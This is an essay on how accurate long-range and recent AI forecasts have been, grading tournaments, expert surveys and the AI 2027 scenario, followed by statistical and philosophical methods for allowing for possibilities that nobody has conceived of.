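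Long-range forecasts have been more accurate about whether a technology would arrive than about when. Experts in the Defense Department's study did best at predicting whether a technology would arrive, and the military forecasts scored well when judged only on whether a technology existed by 2020. Part of this advantage is that a forecast without a date, like Drexler's of molecular manufacturing, is hard to prove wrong.

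## What did forecasts of AI made since 2022 get right and wrong?

Since 2022, researchers have asked large groups of people for forecasts that, unlike most older ones, are numerical and have fixed deadlines. Some of the deadlines for AI have passed. The most common error was expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did, and almost everyone made this error about mathematics.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

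In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on one of the subjects. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the near future well differed from the other participants in their views about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 questions settled so far.

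Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
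|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50 percent every time. The comparison is a little unfair because all four events happened, so anyone who gave high probabilities to everything would have done well. The same improvements in language models also led to all four results, so they count as fewer than four separate mistakes.

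The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not simply underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

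Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The questions favoured these rules because many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

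The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. But with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score and could hide a weak correlation. More questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent.

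### Forecasting one year ahead

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most came from its newsletter and its posts on X, and they were not typical of the public. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts with the outcomes. The starting scores below include updates that the organisers made some weeks after the survey opened.

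| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with known answers) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
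| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On Cybench, many forecasters misjudged how companies would behave rather than what AI could do. They thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because the scores might suggest that their models were dangerous.

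Respondents underestimated revenue more than anything else, partly because the starting figure was out of date. The three companies' true revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is far too low. The people who extended a trend used the right method but assumed too slow a growth rate.

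Respondents to the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for those medians is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50 percent each time.

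People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the survey than those who expected them later. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy about the near future did not help settle a disagreement about the more distant future. The newsletter readers were looking one year ahead, not three like the superforecasters, and had already seen how much the models of 2024 could do, so the results do not show that they are better forecasters.

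### Surveys that keep moving

Other groups have asked AI researchers to forecast decades ahead. Katja Grace led such surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and explains their method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Most of the questions stay the same, so the answers can be compared across surveys.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. They put a 50 percent chance on unaided machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. That was thirteen years earlier than the 2060 forecast from the 738 respondents to the 2022 survey, conducted fourteen months before.

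The wording of the question mattered even more. When the survey instead asked when every occupation could be fully automated, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116. It is hard to see why machines that beat people at every task would need another seventy years to be able to do every job. As AI Impacts notes, the two questions have always produced very different answers, and individual researchers also disagree widely. A median date from such a survey is therefore a poor guide to when anything will happen, though changes in the answers to the same question are still informative.

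The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others, describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Their median forecasts for 2030, which can't be graded yet, are that AI will use 7 percent of US electricity, assist in 18 percent of US working hours and provide daily companionship to 15 percent of adults.

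Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the longest time horizon, at 80 percent success, that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The figure then stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's median and close to the other two.

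The panel has also raised its estimate of how important AI will be by 2040. On a scale where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters were the more sceptical group in 2022, but their median date for AGI is now 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

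Repeated revisions in one direction suggest the earlier forecasts were poor. Someone who expects to move a date forward next year already has a reason to move it now, so well-calibrated forecasters' revisions should be about as likely to go one way as the other. A few revisions in the same direction could still be bad luck, since the same developments surprised everybody.

The AGI question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so panellists are partly forecasting each other's opinions. An earlier LEAP report gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panellists would say that such a scenario best matched events. The institute changed the text after readers pointed out the difference.

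### Mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. One had been solved before 2026, without AI. Several groups had forecast when AI would solve another, but the questions they forecast differed more than they appear to.

More than 1,000 AI researchers took part in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60 percent chance to an easier outcome, that AI would solve or "substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd, who is on the panel, gave a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

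The forecasting website Metaculus set a stricter test in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires the system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5 percent chance of a date before 2030, but only 17 people had answered. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by the Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa, 73 people gave a 1 percent chance that an AI system would solve one before July 2025, and none did.

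As late as April 2026 these forecasts looked reasonable. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single AI result was a "world-beating breakthrough", though some were as good as work in professional journals. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. An AI result on the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known question about polynomials, followed in July, and Fortune (2026) describes the excitement among mathematicians. In August Anthropic's researchers asked its Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American reported that Claude soon stopped working on it but improved a related result, raising a proven lower limit from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

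On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that such a flow can break down in finite time by developing a singularity, a point where it stops being smooth. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

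Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a known estimate. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that several checking programs accepted it and that separate tools confirmed that it proves the intended statement. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library endorsed the proof the next day.

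The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for either result. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In September it wrote that the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" (*Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026)). On 4 December it called the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance and said that people would have to work hard to understand it (*Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026)). OpenAI has said that it will not claim the prize money.

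The LEAP event has happened, fourteen years before its deadline, and so has the event in the researchers' survey, about 28 years before their median date. The Metaculus event has not, because no journal has published either proof. It is also debatable whether the AI worked independently. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) attributes the Navier–Stokes result to mathematicians and AI models working together.

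LEAP's forecast was not as bad as the fourteen years suggest, because a 60 percent chance by 2040 allows for an early success. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, and Todd's 7 percent works out at about 3 percent a year. An event that unlikely does sometimes happen in the first year. But two Millennium problems were solved within three months, and Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, which is too much to attribute plausibly to bad luck.

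### Why trend-followers missed it too

Trend extrapolation did well in the 2022 tournament, and many AI forecasters rely on it, but they had no suitable trend for the Millennium problems. AI had solved none of them in any previous year, so extrapolation predicted that it would continue to solve none. The Decoder reported in late August 2026 that AI had not yet solved any problem in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's list of open problems. The article, published two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, described the Millennium problems as no closer to being solved by AI than by people.

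Forecasters could extrapolate FrontierMath scores, and the AI Digest respondents did so accurately for 2025. But nobody knew what score would correspond to the ability to solve a famous open problem. Todd had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. This was reasonable, and no benchmark of questions with known answers could have shown that it was wrong.

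He also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the FrontierMath benchmark. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He attributes the error to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last and to misreading the scale. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20 percent, because both are doublings. Someone who reads the first rise as a gain of two points will expect the same step from 10 percent to reach only 12.

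Inside knowledge did not help much either. OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The company increased the number of AI agents from about 100 to as many as 10,000 and spent millions of dollars on computing. The agents found the Navier-Stokes proof in about 88 hours. The date of the discovery depended on a rumour and a company's decision to spend heavily on one question, neither of which could be seen in any trend.

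The proof also depended on human mathematicians. It follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. The Clay institute says advances in the field had already raised hopes of a solution, so a specialist in fluid equations may have had better reasons to expect one than a specialist in AI. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August.

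How much OpenAI's model drew on that work is disputed. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw the work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

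A few people expected something like this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of them. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast of July 2025 "pure fantasy". A garbled interview transcript in the notes *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem* seems to contain a guess of 2026 for Navier-Stokes and 2029 for Riemann. Such guesses show that people had thought of the possibility, but they are weak evidence of skill, because if enough people guess, someone will name the right year.

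### Forecasts that were too fast

Todd's October 2026 article scores several groups' forecasts over eighteen months. In his judgement, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. He suggests that when these leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to eighteen.

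Todd grades his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He reports that three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave and two were much too slow. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, so his ranking is less reliable than the individual comparisons, which readers can check. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July.

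Company leaders look worse on a stricter test. By September 2026, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. (The fourth, Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would replace radiologists, dates from 2016.) The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, though such a forecast would satisfy Todd's correction.

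Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds that they were right. He had written in 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". This partly defends the sceptics, because a person could be badly wrong about how soon AI would prove a great theorem and still be right about how soon it would change most people's working lives. Yet AI use at work has grown faster than expected. Most LEAP forecasters thought AI would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent.

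### Grading a story about the future

Some forecasters write scenarios, which make many connected claims. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its claims about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the story takes about eighteen months. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent, and Todd puts it at 70 to 90 percent.

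Progress averaged 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted, or 75 percent if every prediction is weighted equally, but the results varied widely. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Progress on METR's time horizons was 104 percent of the predicted pace according to the model behind the forecast, but 66 percent according to the graph first published, which contained an error.

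Judgements of the written claims are even less precise. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the prediction that AI systems in 2025 would "function more like employees" fairly accurate, but AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's similar prediction as missed. Both verdicts are defensible, because programmers handed whole tasks to AI that year while most other workers did not.

Even with these doubts, the scenario did well for one that many readers thought extreme. But its record does not yet support its most important claim, the jump to superintelligence, which depends on AI speeding up its own development. The grades so far cover only the part in which existing trends continue. If the 65 percent pace continued, the jump would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

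Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, compares its technical claims with its political ones. Kokotajlo correctly described chatbots that would write notes to themselves while reasoning and later turn into agents, and he came close on the computing power of the largest training run of 2024. He was wrong to expect a great surge of AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological networks. Nardo argues that *AI 2027* has a similar record. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but its prediction that China would bring its AI companies under central control had not come true by mid-2026.

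Nardo's explanation is that forecasters could predict capabilities by extending a line on a logarithmic graph, but had no such line for questions like whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI. The AI Digest survey fits this fairly well, since its respondents predicted benchmark scores better than they predicted public concern or OpenAI's decisions about risk. The evidence is still thin, because Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote both scenarios, and anyone checking a story claim by claim has to decide which claims count and what would make them true.

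The mathematics results also complicate the argument, because they were a technical matter and forecasters missed them by years. Nardo could fairly answer that people who trusted the graphs at least erred less than those who did not. But this is a much weaker success, and it becomes less useful if Nardo is right that politics, economics and culture will increasingly decide what happens with AI. *AI 2027* treats the political response as external to its model. A government that wants to know what will happen if it restricts AI development cannot learn much from a forecast that leaves out the government's own choice.

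## How can a forecaster allow for possibilities nobody has thought of?

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagram was a fault tree, which engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. It had six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and the students had to say how many of every 100 failures came from each. Two smaller groups received trees with three of the six branches missing. A student who allowed properly for the missing causes would have moved their whole share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

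| Cause | Full tree | Tree without starting, ignition and mischief | Tree without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | |
| Starting system | 19.5% | | 35.7% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | | 34.3% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "all other problems" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

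When the starting system, ignition and mischief were omitted, the share for "all other problems" should have risen sixfold, but it did not quite double. The rest of the share belonging to the omitted causes went to the causes still listed, almost exactly in proportion to their original shares. Scaling up the remaining answers as if the omitted causes did not exist would have given 43 percent for the battery, 32 for fuel, 12 for the engine and 13 for everything else.

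Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience, given the same shortened tree, assigned 21.5 percent of failures to "all other problems", when the right figure was 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40 percent of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students moved only 16 percent. However, each group had fewer than twenty mechanics. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail, so a short list of dangers can make the whole system look safer.

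Most drivers have heard of ignition trouble and could have thought of it with a little effort. A forecaster of new technology may be missing something that no amount of effort would bring to mind, so the experiment probably understates how badly people allow for such omissions.

### The hypothesis that none of the others is true

Philosophers call the "all other problems" branch the catch-all hypothesis, which is that none of the listed possibilities is true. Abner Shimony introduced it around 1970. As *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* explains, he thought that scientists weigh only a limited set of "seriously proposed hypotheses" and enlarge the set when someone proposes another.

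It is easy to give the catch-all a probability but hard to update it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, requires knowing how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Suppose a scientist gives two theories 45 percent each and the catch-all 10 percent. An experiment then produces a result that had a 1 percent chance if the first theory is true and a 2 percent chance if the second is. If the result had a 50 percent chance under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability rises to 79 percent. If it had a 0.1 percent chance, the probability falls below 1 percent. Nobody can say which of these chances is right, because the catch-all makes no specific prediction.

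The statistician George Barnard saw the difficulty in 1962, before Shimony named the catch-all. In remarks reprinted in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015), he denied that anyone can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Assigning probabilities requires a complete list, because they have to add up to one, but comparing likelihoods does not. In the example, the result favours the second theory over the first by two to one whatever the catch-all contains. A forecaster can therefore compare two named possibilities with some confidence, even with little idea how probable either is.

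This matters most when people argue by elimination, rejecting theories until one is left and accepting that one. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* points out that such an argument fails if there are plausible theories nobody has thought of. The paper treats the catch-all as a stand-in for those theories. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that such theories have usually existed. According to Votsis's review of the book, Stanford holds that scientists throughout history have failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of the day supported about as well as the theories they held. Stanford's main cases are theories of inheritance. Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body sends off particles that build the same part in the child. He seems never to have considered that parent and child might resemble each other because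 both grew from the same line of hereditary material.

The main reply to Stanford is that one can accept much of this history and still believe the well-supported parts of a theory without believing all of it. Chakravartty (2007) compares Stanford's argument to an older one, the pessimistic induction, which infers from the failure of past theories that present theories will fail too. He argues that a good answer to the pessimistic induction would also answer Stanford, and that selective belief is that answer. Meitner and Frisch's work shows why such selectivity is sensible, since they could calculate the energy released by fission without a complete theory of the nucleus.

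Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, ask whether scientists could have conceived of the missing theory at the time. Some alternatives occur to nobody, while others conflict with what scientists believe they know. If Stanford has to allow for alternatives that were inconceivable in this sense, they argue, his scepticism applies only to certain phases of scientific change. Fission was close to inconceivable because the physics of the 1930s seemed to rule it out. A forecaster can allow for cases like that by asking which assumption excludes an outcome and how well anyone has tested it, but this check won't find an idea that has occurred to nobody.

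### Counting the kinds of surprise

Forecasters may be able to estimate the total probability of the missing possibilities even if nobody can describe them. Alan Turing worked out a method for this while breaking codes in the Second World War. I. J. Good, then his statistical assistant and later the forecaster of an "ultraintelligent" machine, developed and published it. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the size of the sample (Cohen and Sackrowitz, 1990, *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes*).

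chance that the next one is of a new kind ≈ n₁/N

The Good-Turing estimate reserves some probability for things not yet observed. Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* illustrates this with someone who logs a thousand garden birds, including 58 blackbirds and one each of several rarer species. If the observer puts the chance that the next bird is a blackbird at 58 in 1,000, and does the same for every other species on the list, the chances add up to one, leaving no chance of a nightingale, which visits occasionally but didn't come during the count. If six species appeared just once, the Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet seen at 6 in 1,000.

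We can see why the kinds seen once matter by removing each bird from the sample in turn and checking whether the other 999 include its species. The species is missing only if that bird was the only one of its kind in the sample, so the share of birds that would have been new is n₁/N. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* tests the estimate by drawing 100 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. In five trials, between 84 and 96 numbers came up exactly once, giving estimates of 84 to 96 percent for the chance that the next number would be new. The true chance was between 90 and 91 percent each time.

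Suppose a historian lists 100 technological surprises, sorts them into kinds, and finds 15 that were each the only one of its kind. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is then about 15 percent.

An older rule, proposed by the mathematician Augustus De Morgan in 1838, gives a very different answer. It adds one extra category for "not yet observed". Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, shows that the rule works like drawing from an urn of coloured balls with one black ball among them. Each coloured ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, and the black ball goes back with a ball of a new colour. After 100 draws from an urn that began with only the black ball, the chance of a new colour is 1 in 101, or about 1 percent, however many colours have appeared only once. The black ball would need about 17.6 times the weight of an ordinary ball to raise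 that chance to 15 percent. Zabell shows that De Morgan's rule belongs to a family of rules with a mathematical justification, but the justification doesn't determine the black ball's weight, which must come from the data or the forecaster's judgement.

Both methods assume that the order of the observations does not matter, as if surprises were drawn at random from a fixed population. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* notes that even this weak assumption can fail when the observations are of animals that move in herds. Discoveries also come in clusters, as when the discovery of fission led within a few years to reactors, plutonium and bombs. The population changes too, because one discovery makes others possible, so the surprises of the nineteenth century are not a sample from those of the twenty-first.

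There is also no natural way to sort inventions into kinds. Anyone counting birds would put two robins in the same species, but a historian could count the transistor and the laser as one kind of surprise (devices based on quantum physics) or as two. The estimate depends on this choice, falling to zero if the kinds are so broad that nothing is ever new and rising to 100 percent if they are so narrow that every invention is the only one of its kind. Even a sound estimate would not show when the next surprise will come or how much it will matter. The method is still a useful check on a forecaster who assigns no probability to the unknown, particularly in a field such as medicine or aviation safety that has long records of similar incidents.

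### Making room for a discovery

A forecaster also has to decide what to do when somebody thinks of a new possibility. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't help, because it only removes possibilities from a list that was complete at the start. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for adding possibilities to the list.

One way to list the possible states of the world is to build them from actions and consequences. Each state assigns one consequence to every available action, so two actions and two consequences give four states (2²). Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine (3²), including the original four. Discovering a third action instead raises it to eight (2³), because each original state splits into two, one for each consequence the new action could have.

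Karni and Vierø assume that people maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose the action with the highest probability-weighted value. They add two assumptions about discoveries. A discovery does not change how people rank lotteries with known odds, and it does not change their ranking of actions that differ only in the old states. It follows that the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same:

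P_new(s)/P_new(s′) = P_old(s)/P_old(s′)

One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but not finding a continent. Suppose he had given the first three chances of 20, 50 and 30 percent, then learned that an unknown continent might be in the way and gave that 40 percent. The old chances would shrink to 12, 30 and 18 percent, keeping their ratios the same. When the discovery is a new action, each old state splits into a group of states, and the ratios hold between those groups. The students in the fault-tree experiment did something similar without instruction, giving the battery about 1.4 times the share they gave the fuel system whether or not the other causes were listed.

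The rule does not determine the 40 percent. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, but reply that ordinary Bayesianism has the same problem because it doesn't specify what probabilities to start with. That is a fair reply to other Bayesians, but it is little help to a forecaster, who wants to know how much probability to reserve for the continent before anyone has sighted it. In a sequel, Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and who can assign those discoveries a probability and a value. The model shows that such beliefs can be coherent, but not what they should be.

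The rule that ratios stay fixed also seems to be wrong in some cases. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. Suppose a physicist of the time thought 20 and 40 million years equally likely, then realised that the Earth might contain an unknown source of heat. Both ages were already on the list, but the new idea favours the greater one, so the ratio of their probabilities should change. Steele and Stefánsson examine the rule in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. In Stefánsson's summary, they conclude that keeping the ratios is "not generally fitting" and defend a more restricted principle.

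Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples from the philosopher Anna Mahtani by having the person first work out what the possibilities now are, and only then assign probabilities to them. Kelvin's contemporary would realise that the possibilities on the old list were really "20 million years, with no unknown heat" and "40 million years, with no unknown heat". The ratio between their probabilities could stay the same even though the ratio between the probabilities of the two ages changed. This preserves the rule, but most of the difficulty now lies in the first step, which requires knowledge of the subject.

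### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with a possibility that forecasters nearly always leave off the list, which is that their own reasoning contains a mistake. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument:

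P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument were flawed, the last term is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Making the calculation more precise would barely change the total, because almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake in the argument.

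An error rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though they have good reason to be careful.

Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Kelvin's theory was incomplete. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar gap at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama,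 where cables for different safety systems ran close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. If each system fails once in a hundred times and the failures are independent, all five will fail together once in ten billion times, but that figure doesn't apply when one fire can reach them all.

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for an American collider had used about thirty steps of reasoning to put one such risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. The analysis did contain a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions, and we would not be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and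 Nick Bostrom corrected this gap after the collider had been running for five years, and their estimate of the risk was even lower.

The method's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of the event if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has a good idea what it is for the accelerators. A machine can be safe even if the proof of its safety is flawed, and when an act has no plausible way of causing harm, such as dropping a pencil, they expect the remote chances of disaster from doing it and from not doing it to cancel out. The formula leaves P(X|not A) unknown, but shows where it enters the estimate and how large it would have to be to matter. It also suggests adding a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions, which makes it less likely that every argument has failed.

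Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed matters most when a technology forecast is nearly certain, and it pulls the forecast towards the middle. This applies both to proofs that a device is impossible and to arguments that one is almost sure to arrive. Suppose a forecaster is 99.9 percent sure that a technology will arrive by 2050, but there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is flawed and an even chance of arrival if it is. The probability of arrival falls to 97.4 percent, and the chance of failure rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 38. The same correction would move a forecast of 40 percent only to 40.5 percent.

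### Do surprises delay a technology or bring it forward?

Many forecasters allow for the unknown by adding time. The best-known evidence for doing so comes from *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), in which Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 percent of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule. Surprises such as unexpected rock, a supplier's bankruptcy or a court order can delay construction, and few surprises speed it up.

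A commenter on an online forum, davidconrad, has found the same in civil engineering and in bringing consumer products to market, where unknown unknowns are mostly "blockers". He says this does not seem true of computer chips or solar panels, where surprises have helped about as often as they have hindered, or have even tended to speed things up. One comment is not much evidence, but he asks a good question about what makes the difference.

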